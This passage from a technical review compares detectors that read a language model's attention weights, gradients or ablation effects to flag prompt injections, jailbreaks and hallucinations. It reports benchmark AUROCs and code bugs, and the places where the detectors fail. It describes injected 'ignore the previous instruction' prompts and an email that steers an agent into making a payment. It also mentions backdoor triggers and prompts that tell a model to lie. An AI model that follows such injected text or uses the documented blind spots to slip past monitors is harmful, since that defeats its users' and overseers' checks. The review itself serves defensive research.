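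To test whether the loss of attention matters, they tried to reverse it. Their defense, Attention Sharpening, divides the raw attention scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax, which concentrates attention on the tokens that already have the most. At a temperature of 0.5, two tokens with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would instead get 0.69 and 0.31. With this defense, 51% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked, averaged over the four models. Ordinary answers got slightly worse, with a GPT-4 judge preferring them to an older model's 81% of the time, down from 83%. Their earlier defense, Token Highlighter, did about as well, and attention on the request recovered as they increased its strength.

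This is weaker causal evidence than it looks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening can concentrate attention on the attack text as easily as on the request, and they expect it to disrupt the jailbreak either way.

The attention rate also can't be used directly as a detection score, because computing it requires knowing which part of the prompt is the harmful request. Prompt injection is easier in this respect, since the application assembles the prompt and can record where the instruction ends and the data begins.

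### Attention Tracker, step by step

For one head, let A(I) be the total attention from the last token to the instruction, and A(D) the total attention to the data. The head's *focus score* is

FS = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

If the head puts 0.12 of its attention on the instruction and 0.28 on the data, the focus score is 0.12/0.40, or 0.30. The remaining 0.60 falls on tokens outside both, such as the markers that start the text or the user's turn.

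This is the formula in the public code. The paper instead defines the score as A(I) alone, which would be 0.12 here. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) points out this discrepancy. The two formulas need different thresholds, and they also behave differently when the amount of attention on the markers varies. Suppose a second prompt has 0.24 on the instruction and 0.56 on the data. The paper's score doubles, although the balance between instruction and data is the same, while the ratio stays at 0.30. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio in its detector for this reason.

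Most heads don't show the distraction effect, so Attention Tracker first has to find those that do. This happens once per model:

1. Take the instruction "Say xxxxxx" and 30 random sentences written by GPT-4, and run the model with each sentence as the data.
2. Run it again with the same sentences, each followed by an injected instruction to ignore the previous one and say a random word.
3. For every head, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the score in each group, and keep the head if

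μ(benign) − k·σ(benign) > μ(attack) + k·σ(attack)

The default for k is 4. Suppose a head has a benign mean of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.03) and an attack mean of 0.35 (standard deviation 0.04). The benign mean minus four standard deviations is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58, and the attack mean plus four standard deviations is 0.35 + 0.16 = 0.51. The first value is larger, so the head is kept. With k = 5, both values would be 0.55 and the head would be dropped.

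An equivalent rule divides the difference between the means by the sum of the standard deviations and keeps the head if the ratio exceeds k. This head's ratio is 0.35/0.07 = 5. The rule favors consistent responses over strong ones. For example, a head with means of 0.80 and 0.40 and standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06 has a larger difference but fails because its ratio is only 2.9.

To score a new prompt, the detector averages the focus scores of the selected heads and flags the prompt if the average is below a threshold, which is 0.5 by default in the public code. If three heads score 0.30, 0.42 and 0.36, for example, the average is 0.36, so the detector would flag the prompt.

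The choice of heads makes a large difference. On one test set, averaging over all 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B gave an AUROC of 0.821. Setting k = 2 kept about 10% of the heads and raised the AUROC to 0.906. Setting k = 4 kept about three heads (0.3%) and raised the AUROC to 0.986, but at k = 5 only one head remained and the AUROC fell to 0.869.

The method estimates parameters from labeled examples, so Kawasaki and Lee object to Hung and colleagues calling it "training-free". It doesn't train a classifier, update the model or use an existing injection dataset. But on Llama-3-8B, it estimates two means and two standard deviations for each of 1,024 heads, from 60 prompts labeled benign or attack. These prompts all share one instruction, and the attacks differ only in the sentence and the random word. The standard deviations are therefore probably much smaller than in real traffic, which may be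 why any heads pass a test as strict as k = 4. An operator also needs examples to set the threshold.

Attention Tracker uses attention weights that the model already computes, so Hung and colleagues call its overhead negligible, but storing those weights takes memory. The standard way to expose them keeps a full table for every head, with one row and one column per token. Kawasaki and Lee measured peak memory rising from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Attention Tracker uses only the last row of each table, so code that saved just that row could avoid most of the increase, though they did not write such code.

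### What Attention Tracker achieved

Hung and colleagues tested five models on two datasets. The first, Open-Prompt-Injection, pairs ordinary tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection, with one as the user's instruction and the other as the injected instruction. They used 2,000 of its prompts, covering five tasks and four kinds of attack. The second dataset, from the company deepset, has a test set of 116 prompts.

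Kawasaki and Lee later repeated the deepset test after fixing a bug in the public code. On most of the models, the code inserted the start-of-text marker twice, which shifted every later token by one position. It also overestimated the lengths of the instruction and the data by one token. These errors made it sum attention over slightly wrong spans of text. The table shows AUROCs.

| Model | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset | deepset, corrected code |
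|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The results hold except on Llama, but Llama's AUROC returned to 0.98 when Kawasaki and Lee selected the heads on deepset's training data instead of the synthetic sentences.

The alternatives were much less consistent. Prompt-Guard, a text classifier that Meta trained on a large collection of attacks, had an AUROC of 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.75 on deepset. A detector from the company Protect AI had 0.69 and 0.90, respectively. Hung and colleagues also tried telling the model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under test, expecting an injection to stop it from repeating the word. The AUROC of this method on Open-Prompt-Injection ranged from 0.27 to 0.99, depending on the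 model.

The deepset result is less informative about real use than it seems. The dataset contains no trusted instructions, so Hung and colleagues put "Say xxxxxx" before every prompt, the same instruction they had used to select the heads. They also tried 13 other texts in its place on a small Qwen2 model. The AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, with "Say xxxxxx" scoring highest, but the meaningless string "asfdsasd" still gave 0.97. That string gives the model no task to follow, so on this dataset the score seems to reflect how strongly the data attracts attention, whether or not the data conflicts with an instruction.

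Hung and colleagues found that making the data longer lowered the focus score only slightly. They did not test the long, structured tool results that agents read. Kawasaki and Lee later found an average AUROC of just 0.57 on such tool results.

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a further weakness in Attention Tracker. Its benchmark covers eight application areas, such as coding and shopping, and includes harmless text that contains instructions. For example, a grammar tool may advise simplifying complex sentences, which helps with the user's task. On Qwen3-8B, Attention Tracker missed 1–49% of attacks injected through tool results, depending on the area, with false-positive rates of 1–15%. When a user's own message contradicted the operator's system prompt, it missed 49–95%, with false-positive rates of at most 2%.

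The detector missed many of these messages and raised almost no false alarms, which suggests that the threshold was too low for them. A higher threshold would catch more, though Jia and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it would add. Their result is strong evidence that a single threshold doesn't suit both kinds of attack, but it doesn't show that the focus score ranks the messages badly.

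### Training a classifier on every head

Attention Tracker discards most of what it measures. It weights all the selected heads equally, however well each one separates attacks from harmless prompts, and it can never select a head whose attention to the instruction rises under attack. Several later detectors instead give the scores of all heads to a trained classifier. One of these is AttnDA, which Kawasaki and Lee propose in the same paper.

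Qin and colleagues compute the focus score of every head and fit two logistic regressions, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. One predicts whether the prompt contains an injection, and the other predicts whether the model will follow it. Their system, BASIS, refuses a prompt only if both predictions are positive, so an injection the model would ignore doesn't stop the user's task.

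The two classifiers learn different things from the same features. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary of the results, the classifier trained to detect an attack's presence had an AUROC of 1.000 on that task, but only 0.707 at ranking attacks the model followed above those it ignored. The classifier trained to make that second distinction averaged 0.953 on it. Attention can apparently reveal both presence and success, and the training labels determine which one a detector picks up. This qualifies the earlier finding, based on a single average over a few selected heads, that attention mainly tracks success.

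AlignSentinel, Jia and colleagues' detector, uses the attention from every token of the untrusted text to every token of the instruction, in every head, rather than only the attention from the last token. Its simpler version averages over these token pairs to get one number per head, then feeds those numbers to a small neural network. The network classifies the text as having an instruction that conflicts with the task, an instruction that supports it, or no instruction. Separating the two harmless classes improved attack detection compared with a yes-or-no classifier.

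AlignSentinel's error rates were at most 1% on its own benchmark with Qwen3-8B. This setting is favorable because AlignSentinel was trained on other agents from the same application areas, and GPT-4o wrote both the training and test examples. On IHEval, a benchmark by other researchers, the simpler version of AlignSentinel missed 10–16% of user messages that conflicted with the system prompt.

### AttentionDefense

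In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker, so the user's message contains no trusted instruction. *AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) therefore uses a system prompt as the trusted text. It runs each message through a small Microsoft model, either Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) or Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion), and reads that model's attention instead of the protected model's. This makes the method usable with closed models, whose attention weights only the developer can normally see. The drawback is that the small model may respond to a jailbreak differently from the protected model.

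The small model gets a short system prompt, such as an instruction to refuse any request to disregard instructions, followed by the user's message. It then generates one token. The features are the attention weights from that token to each token of the system prompt, taken from every head in the last layer. A 20-token system prompt and a layer with 32 heads give 20 × 32 = 640 features, however long the user's message is.

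Before classification, Siska and Sankaran standardize the weights within each head by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. As written, their formula does this separately for each message, so the weights (0.02, 0.04, 0.06) and (0.10, 0.20, 0.30) would both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). If the code follows the formula, the classifier's input shows how attention is spread over the words of the system prompt, but not how much attention the prompt receives in total, which is close to what Attention Tracker measures.

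The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Siska and Sankaran also tried three others. XGBoost, which also uses decision trees, had the highest F1 when they could choose the best threshold. But only the random forest could reach a precision above 0.99, which they considered necessary in a real product.

They trained it on 1,400 jailbreaks from the TrustLLM benchmark and 4,500 harmless prompts that GPT-4 generated. For testing, they used 269 well-known jailbreaks collected from the internet, 577 new variants written by a system of cooperating language models, and 2,000 harmless questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions. They compared the method with random forests trained on text embeddings, which represent the meaning or wording of a message as numbers, and with GPT-4 as a judge. The table gives the F1 score at a precision above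 0.99.

| Detector | Well-known jailbreaks | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sentence Transformer embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI ada-2 embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 |

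An F1 of 0.86 at a precision of 0.99 means the detector caught about 76% of the jailbreaks. On the new variants, it flagged at most about four of the 2,000 harmless questions. Siska and Sankaran emphasize that Phi-2 did equally well on both sets of jailbreaks, while the ada-2 embeddings did noticeably worse on the new ones. They think embeddings capture what a message means, while attention captures how a model responds to it. The ada-2 results support this, but the Sentence Transformer's performance hardly changed between the two sets, and the word frequencies did better on the new variants.

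The absolute numbers probably overstate how well the method works. Natural Questions contains short queries, while many jailbreaks are long and elaborate. Harmless messages that are also long, or that give the model a role to play, would be a harder test. Siska and Sankaran also tried many system prompts, combining three instructions about harmful content with three about attempts to override instructions, and chose the best one for each model by its results on the new variants themselves.

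Phi-2 did much better than Phi-3.5-mini, which at first seems odd because only Phi-3.5-mini had safety training. On the new variants, Phi-3.5-mini gave a refusal or similarly cautious answer 41% of the time and Phi-2 only 8%. Siska and Sankaran conclude that fine-tuned models may be poor sources of this signal. GradSafe, by contrast, almost stopped working without safety training. But the two Phi models also differ in size and generation, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of safety training.

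Siska and Sankaran use "explainable" to mean that a person can view the attention weights as a heat map over the system prompt. In their examples, a harmless question and a jailbreak produce visibly different patterns. This explanation is fairly weak. The heat map covers only the system prompt, which the operator wrote, so it doesn't show which part of the user's message caused the alarm. It also doesn't show how the random forest combined the 640 weights, so the most brightly colored word may not have influenced the decision.

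Relying on the system prompt also creates practical problems. If it is poorly worded, attention looks much the same for harmless messages and jailbreaks. Every change to the wording changes the features, so the operator has to rerun all the training prompts through the small model and train a new classifier.

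## Predicting hallucinations from attributions and attention

In a *contextual hallucination*, the answer contradicts text in the prompt or adds to it, like the ticket summary with a wrong phone number. In a *factual hallucination*, the answer is false whatever the prompt contains. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024) gives an example in which Falcon-7B completed "Tsar Peter I was born in" with "1984" and then described a degree from a Croatian university.

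With a contextual hallucination, the right answer is in the prompt, so a detector can measure how much the model uses it. A detector can't do this for a factual hallucination, because the prompt contains only the question, and the right answer is in the model's parameters, if the model has it at all.

The same attention signal can work when the model is given a relevant passage and fail when it isn't. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) measured how widely the last token of an answer spreads its attention in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On a dataset that supplies a relevant passage, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87–0.94. On three datasets without a passage, the AUROC was 0.49–0.77. A linear activation probe exceeded 0.90 on all four datasets.

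The answers came from the datasets, though, so the experiment shows what happens when a model reads a wrong answer, not when it generates one. The good attention results also came from the first layer, which has little information beyond the words and their positions, so a difference in wording between the right and wrong answers might explain part of these results.

### Attribution entropy

The simplest hypothesis about attribution is that a correct answer depends on a few words of the input, while a hallucinated one depends a little on many. *Entropy* measures this spread. If pᵢ is token i's share of the total attribution, then

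H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four tokens with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.36 bits, while four equal shares give 2 bits. The maximum for n tokens is log₂ n, so longer inputs tend to have higher entropy whether or not the model hallucinates.

Translation is a good place to test the hypothesis, because each translated word should depend on a few words of the source. Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, studied a Romanian-to-English model whose output was sometimes unrelated to the source. For example, it translated a sentence about a journalist founding a periodical as a clause about an EU directive. Human raters had scored the translations from 0 to 100. Tang and colleagues counted the 567 scoring below 25 as hallucinated and the 3,134 scoring above 85 as correct, and left out the rest.

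They then computed integrated gradients for every word the model produced. The entropy of these attributions over the source sentence averaged 3.91 for hallucinated translations and 3.51 for correct ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each group. If both groups are roughly normally distributed, this feature alone would have an AUROC of about 0.71. The entropy over the words already translated was also higher for hallucinations, at 2.47 compared with 1.73.

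An XGBoost classifier trained on these entropies, plus two measures of how the attributions changed from one word to the next, reached an F1 of 0.61 at identifying hallucinated tokens. That score is modest, given that all the borderline translations had been removed. But the labels were crude, because every token in a hallucinated sentence, including words like "the", was labeled as hallucinated.

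A training experiment provides better evidence for the hypothesis. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a penalty on source entropy, translated its output back into Romanian, and compared the result with the original. The BLEU score, a measure of overlapping phrases, was 38.3, versus 28.9 after the same fine-tuning without the penalty. The spread of attribution therefore seems connected to this kind of error, at least in a model that often ignores its source.

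### Four signals before the first word

Snyder and colleagues tested the hypothesis on factual questions, using six open models with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters from the OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon families. They used 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and made three more sets from T-REx, a collection of facts. The T-REx sets cover capitals, founders and places of birth, and each has 7,379 to 10,000 questions. The models got no supporting text. An answer counted as a hallucination if it did not contain the reference answer. A manual check of 100 labels found two errors.

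They recorded four signals at the point where the model has read the question and is about to produce its first token:

1. The probability of every possible first token.
2. The integrated gradients of the first token with respect to each token of the question, using 50 steps from a baseline of zeros.
3. What they call the self-attention scores of the last layer.
4. The activations of the fully connected part of the last layer.

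Each signal had its own classifier, trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest. The classifier for integrated gradients was a recurrent network, which takes in the scores one at a time, because the number of attributions varies with the length of the question. The other three classifiers were ordinary networks with one hidden layer. The table gives AUROCs over the 24 combinations of model and question set.

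| Signal | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| First-token probabilities | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Self-attention | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Fully connected activations | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Self-attention did best on places of birth, with 0.81 for both OpenLLaMA-13B and Falcon-40B. Integrated gradients performed close to chance in more than half the cases. A classifier that used all four signals did no better than the best single signals.

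The "self-attention scores" that Snyder and colleagues used were probably the vector that the attention part of the layer outputs, which is a kind of hidden activation, rather than the attention weights that Attention Tracker uses. They fed the scores to a network with a fixed number of inputs, but the number of attention weights also varies with the length of the question. If the scores were hidden activations, the two best signals in this experiment were both activation probes.

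### Why integrated gradients did worst

Integrated gradients are the only signal of the four that a person could read as an explanation. For example, when Falcon-40B correctly answers that the resort town of Sliema is on Malta, the attribution is concentrated on "town" and "island". When it wrongly names Robert the Bruce as the guardian of Scotland in 1297, the attribution is spread over the whole question. Across all the questions, this pattern mostly disappears.

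One likely reason is that the attributions were computed for the first token of the response, which was a line break in 96% of cases. Most of the attributions therefore divide up the probability of a line break, which has little to do with subjects such as Malta or Robert the Bruce. The activations at the same position are less affected, since they can already contain information about the words that will follow. *Localize and Neutralize* found the same problem with first tokens that an attack leaves unchanged. The choice of token may not be the whole explanation, because Snyder and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments with other answer tokens.

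The hypothesis also fits factual questions less well than translation. The answer to "What is the capital of England?" should depend mainly on "England", whether or not the model has learned the capital. Attribution can show that the model used the right word, but not that it retrieved the right fact. Attribution entropy was actually lower on average for hallucinated answers on the T-REx questions, though it was slightly higher on TriviaQA.

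The classifier may have been faulty too. Of its 24 AUROCs, 15 are below 0.5, and the lowest two, both on capitals, are 0.34 and 0.35. With 2,000 test questions, a useless classifier's AUROC should have a standard error of about 0.013, so both are more than ten standard errors below chance. A classifier trained and tested on random parts of the same dataset has no obvious reason to rank answers backwards. This experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that integrated gradients contain no information about factual hallucinations.

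Parameter gradients, which GradSafe also uses, do help. *Grad Detect* (2026) averages them over labeled examples of correct answers, incorrect answers and non-answers to get a reference for each. It beat detectors based on the model's confidence by 3–8 percentage points. It also predicted with 94–99% accuracy whether the model would decline to answer, so the main difficulty is separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

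### Lookback Lens

When the prompt supplies the facts, attention weights offer a more direct measure. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare a head's attention on the prompt with its attention on the response so far. For each head and each generated token, the *lookback ratio* is

LR = A(prompt) / (A(prompt) + A(response))

where A(prompt) is the average attention weight per prompt token and A(response) is the average per response token. If these averages are 0.004 and 0.012, the ratio is 0.004/0.016, or 0.25.

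The formula uses averages, whereas the focus score uses totals, so they can give quite different impressions. Suppose the prompt has 160 tokens and the response has 30 so far. The head in the example then puts 160 × 0.004 = 0.64 of its attention on the prompt and 0.36 on the response, even though each response token gets, on average, three times as much as each prompt token. The advantage of averages is that a head that spreads its attention evenly has a ratio of 0.5, however long the response becomes.

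Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, which gives 1,024 ratios per token. Lookback Lens averages each ratio over a span of text and feeds the averages to logistic regression. For training data, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 97% of a small sample.

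The detector was tested in two settings. In the first, someone has already divided the response into spans that are entirely hallucinated or entirely sound. In the second, the detector scores windows of eight tokens, and a window counts as hallucinated if any part of it is. Only the second resembles live use. The baseline is a classifier trained on the hidden activations of layer 28, using the same data and labels. The table gives AUROCs, with the training task in the column headings.

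| Test setting | Lookback Lens, questions | Lookback Lens, summaries | Activations, questions | Activations, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans, same task | 0.912 | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.833 |
| Marked spans, other task | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.836 | 0.847 |
| Windows, same task | 0.871 | 0.853 | 0.973 | 0.952 |
| Windows, other task | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.577 | 0.588 |

The two perform about equally on marked spans. On windows, activations score about 10 points higher on the training task and 7 or 8 points lower on the other task, where neither is good.

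Activations did better on windows than on marked spans, which is odd because windows can mix hallucinated and non-hallucinated text. Neighboring windows overlap almost completely. If windows from one response ended up in both the training and test data, a classifier with thousands of input features could partly recognize the response, which would inflate its score.

For some heads, more attention on the source went with accurate text, while for others more attention on the response did, and the classifier needed both kinds. So reduced attention to the source is only part of what distinguishes hallucinated text. The signal is also spread across many heads. In the transfer from questions to summaries, the AUROC on marked spans was 0.853 with all heads, 0.828 with 100, and 0.712 with only the ten most heavily weighted. Attention Tracker, by contrast, did best with about three heads.

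Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to improve the model's output. At each step, the model generated eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, and they kept the one the detector scored as least likely to contain a hallucination. On XSum, another set of news articles, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The activation classifier produced no improvement, although it had performed much better on windows from the task it was trained on.

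### Attention on the passage alone

The lookback ratio covers the whole prompt, including the question and any instructions. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, use only the attention on the supplied passage. For each head and each generated token, they reduce the weights a₁, a₂, … on the passage to one number in one of four ways:

- **Sum:** the total attention on the passage, Σ aᵢ.
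- **Entropy:** how widely that attention is spread, −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ.
- **CosSim:** the average cosine similarity between this head's weights and those of the other heads in the layer.
- **JS-Div:** the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far two distributions differ, between this head's weights and the layer's average.

Such a detector has to use attention weights from the right step, because the weights a model computes while choosing a token cannot depend on which token it chooses. Matys and colleagues therefore describe each token by the weights from the next step, when the model first processes that token.

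They compared their method with hidden activations and a retrained Lookback Lens on Llama-2-7B, using eight-token windows and GPT-4o's labels. They tested only on datasets other than the training dataset. "Selected heads" means that a procedure first discarded some heads.

| Trained on | Tested on | Activations, layer 24 | Lookback Lens | AggTruth Sum, all heads | AggTruth Sum, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
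| Questions (NQ) | Questions (HotpotQA) | 0.717 | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Questions (NQ) | Summaries (XSum) | 0.625 | 0.643 | 0.582 | 0.670 |
| Questions (NQ) | Summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.629 | 0.681 | 0.697 | 0.710 |
| Summaries (CNN/DM) | Summaries (XSum) | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.706 |
| Summaries (CNN/DM) | Questions (HotpotQA) | 0.707 | 0.523 | 0.722 | 0.724 |
| Summaries (CNN/DM) | Questions (NQ) | 0.628 | 0.521 | 0.660 | 0.660 |

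Lookback Lens dropped almost to chance when transferred from summaries to questions, although its own paper reports 0.660 for the same model and pair of datasets. The two evaluations used different prompts, and the lookback ratio may be sensitive to this difference because it includes the entire prompt.

The last column overstates AggTruth's performance, because Matys and colleagues tried several ways of selecting heads and reported the one that did best on these same test datasets. With all the heads, AggTruth trained on questions does worse than Lookback Lens on two of the three datasets. When trained on summaries, it leads with or without head selection.

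Results on newer models are mixed. Among detectors trained on summaries and tested on HotpotQA, those using activations beat AggTruth with Llama-3.1-8B, 0.860 to 0.766, but with Gemma-2-9B they reached at most 0.604, while AggTruth reached 0.749.

Both methods treat all words in a window alike, although a model hardly needs the passage to write "the" or "of". *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates the words by part of speech. It converts the model's internal state into a next-token probability after each step of the computation and credits each step with the change. For example, a token's probability might start at 0.01, gain 0.29 from attention, 0.40 from the feed-forward parts of the layers and 0.10 from the final normalization, and end at 0.80. *TPA* then divides attention's 0.29 among the question, the passage, the response so far and the current token, which makes seven sources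 in all, counting the starting probability. The features are each source's contributions to nouns, numbers and other parts of speech.

In one example from Lu and colleagues, a small contribution from the passage to nouns and a large contribution from the final normalization to numbers were both signs of hallucination. They report that their detector outperformed earlier ones on five models. The contributions can be unfaithful even though they add up exactly to the token's probability. The formula that divides a layer's contribution among its heads gives every head a share with the same sign, even a head that made the token less likely.

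### Attention maps as graphs

Other detectors treat a head's attention weights as a graph, with tokens as nodes and weights as link strengths, and predict hallucinations from the graph's overall shape. They don't require the passage to be identified in the prompt, so they also work on questions without one.

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) use the attention graph's *Laplacian*, a matrix whose eigenvalues reveal features such as bottlenecks. They hypothesize that hallucinations come from a disturbed flow of information between tokens. The Laplacian is D − A, where A holds the attention weights and D is a diagonal matrix of the average attention each token receives from itself and all later tokens.

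Eigenvalues are usually expensive to compute, but not here. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the matrix is triangular, and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are the entries on its diagonal. Suppose a text has three tokens with these weights:

| | On token 1 | On token 2 | On token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

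Token 1 receives an average attention of (1 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.7. Subtracting its attention to itself, which is 1, gives an eigenvalue of −0.3. The same calculation gives 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05 for token 2 and 0 for token 3. The detector, LapEigvals, takes the largest eigenvalues from every head, compresses them to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 over six question-answering datasets. On TriviaQA it reached 0.889, compared with 0.843 for the eigenvalues of the attention weights, which are each token's attention to itself.

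In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) track how the graph changes from layer to layer. They average the heads in each layer, keep only the strongest links, and record the layers at which each loop in the graph appears and disappears. For instance, if tokens A, B and C are all linked in layer 5 and the link between A and C is gone in layer 6, one loop has ended. They expected hallucinations to produce many short-lived loops. A random forest classifies the record of when loops appear and disappear.

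On FAVA, a dataset with human labels, HalluZig had an AUROC of 0.82 when Llama-2-7B processed the passages, compared with 0.72 for an earlier score based on each token's attention to itself. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, HalluZig detected only 27% of the hallucinations, and the earlier score detected 15%. These figures are the best of several runs with different random seeds.

### Attention sinks

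Models often put much of their attention on a few tokens with little meaning, called *attention sinks*, such as the marker that starts the text. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, argue that several of the detectors above work because they measure sinks indirectly. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives, which is 0.7 for token 1 in the table above. Their detector, SinkProbe, applies logistic regression to the few highest sink scores from each head.

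Their experiments are also the best comparison of these methods, because they used the same answers, labels and kind of classifier for nearly all of them. Figures from separate papers can't be compared this way. For example, on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, LapEigvals scored 0.829 in its original paper, 0.757 in the SinkProbe paper and 0.589 when Samaga and colleagues reran it. They attribute much of the discrepancy to labels. Their judge model put 711 of the 817 answers in one class, compared with about 500 in the original experiment, and they also generated the answers at a different temperature.

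The next table gives the average AUROC for three of the four models in the SinkProbe paper, over seven datasets covering factual questions, reading comprehension and mathematics. MTopDiv is a topological method that links the response tokens to the prompt by the shortest possible tree, counting strong attention as a short distance.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
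| Each token's attention to itself | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.793 |
| LapEigvals | 0.778 | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| MTopDiv | 0.786 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.783 | 0.822 | 0.826 |
| SinkProbe | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

SinkProbe came first in 23 of the 28 model and dataset combinations, but usually by less than two points, which is often within the variation between test runs. The simplest feature, each token's attention to itself, scored only about two to four points lower. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) reports that another set of attention features substantially outperformed Laplacian eigenvalues, and that adding each head's average self-attention improved the results for several models.

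The claim that these detectors all measure sinks is strongest for LapEigvals, because each Laplacian eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. But the first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is its sink score minus 1, which is never positive. In the three-token example, the first token has the highest sink score and the lowest eigenvalue. LapEigvals keeps the largest eigenvalues, so it will normally leave out the biggest sink, which SinkProbe puts first.

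The connection with Lookback Lens is looser. An attention sink in the response takes attention away from the prompt and lowers the lookback ratio, while a sink in the prompt can raise the ratio even if the model doesn't use the rest of the prompt. The formula printed in the SinkProbe paper puts attention to the response in the numerator, so a lookback ratio of 0.25 becomes 0.75. Logistic regression works equally well with either version, but a threshold copied from one to the other would be wrong.

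It is still unclear why sinks would be related to hallucinations. A sink with a small value vector has little effect on a head's output, even if it receives a lot of attention. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, where SinkProbe's classifier put the most weight, the size of the heads' outputs also differed most between hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers. This suggests that the sinks that help predict hallucinations are ones that affect the computation, but the study didn't change the sinks to test whether the hallucinations would change too.

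SinkProbe is harder to run efficiently than Attention Tracker. A token's sink score depends on the attention it receives from every later token, and the fast attention code that most operators use never stores those weights. Specialized code could instead keep a running total for each token and head.

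## Measuring influence by removing parts of the input

Attribution by removal runs the model again without a passage, which gives more direct evidence of how much the passage matters than gradients or attention weights do. The removed part can be a single token, a whole email, the user's request or a layer of the network.

Suppose a user asks an agent (a model that can call tools such as a payment service) to summarize an email, and the agent proposes a payment. The model gives this payment call a probability of 0.90 with the full input, 0.05 without the email and 0.85 without the user's request. Detectors for agents often compare the logarithms of such probabilities. For a part X of the context C and a proposed action Y, the influence of X is

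Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

With natural logarithms, the email's influence is ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and the request's is ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.06. The payment depends almost entirely on the email rather than on the user's request, as one would expect if the email contains an injection.

The test can miss influential text when other text in the input has the same effect. If a second email repeats the instruction, removing either one might lower the probability only to 0.88. Each email would then have an influence of 0.02, although together they cause the payment. Removal can also overstate influence. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that zeroing a component of a network exaggerates its importance by taking the network outside its training data.

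### LLMScan

Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *LLMScan*, use the effects of many small removals as features for a classifier. They replace each prompt token in turn with "-" and record how much the attention weights change in nine heads spread over the first, middle and last layers. They then skip each layer in turn and record the change in the raw score of the first output token.

They measured how tokens affect attention rather than the output scores because the attention distances were typically between 2 and 3, while changes in the output scores were mostly below 0.2. This is a weak reason, since a distance computed over many weights tends to be larger than a change in one score, whether or not it is more informative.

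Prompts differ in length, so the detector summarizes the token effects by their mean, standard deviation, range, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy-tailed it is). Llama-2-7B adds one effect for each of its 32 layers, for a total of 37 features. One small neural network classifies the token features, another classifies the layer effects, and the detector averages their log probabilities.

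Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of misbehavior on four models. One is the *backdoor*, a planted behavior that a trigger word sets off.

| Task | Misbehavior prompts | Comparison prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | a question with an instruction to lie | the question alone | 0.92–1.00 |
| Jailbreaks | harmful requests altered by one of three attack methods | plain harmful requests | 0.98–1.00 |
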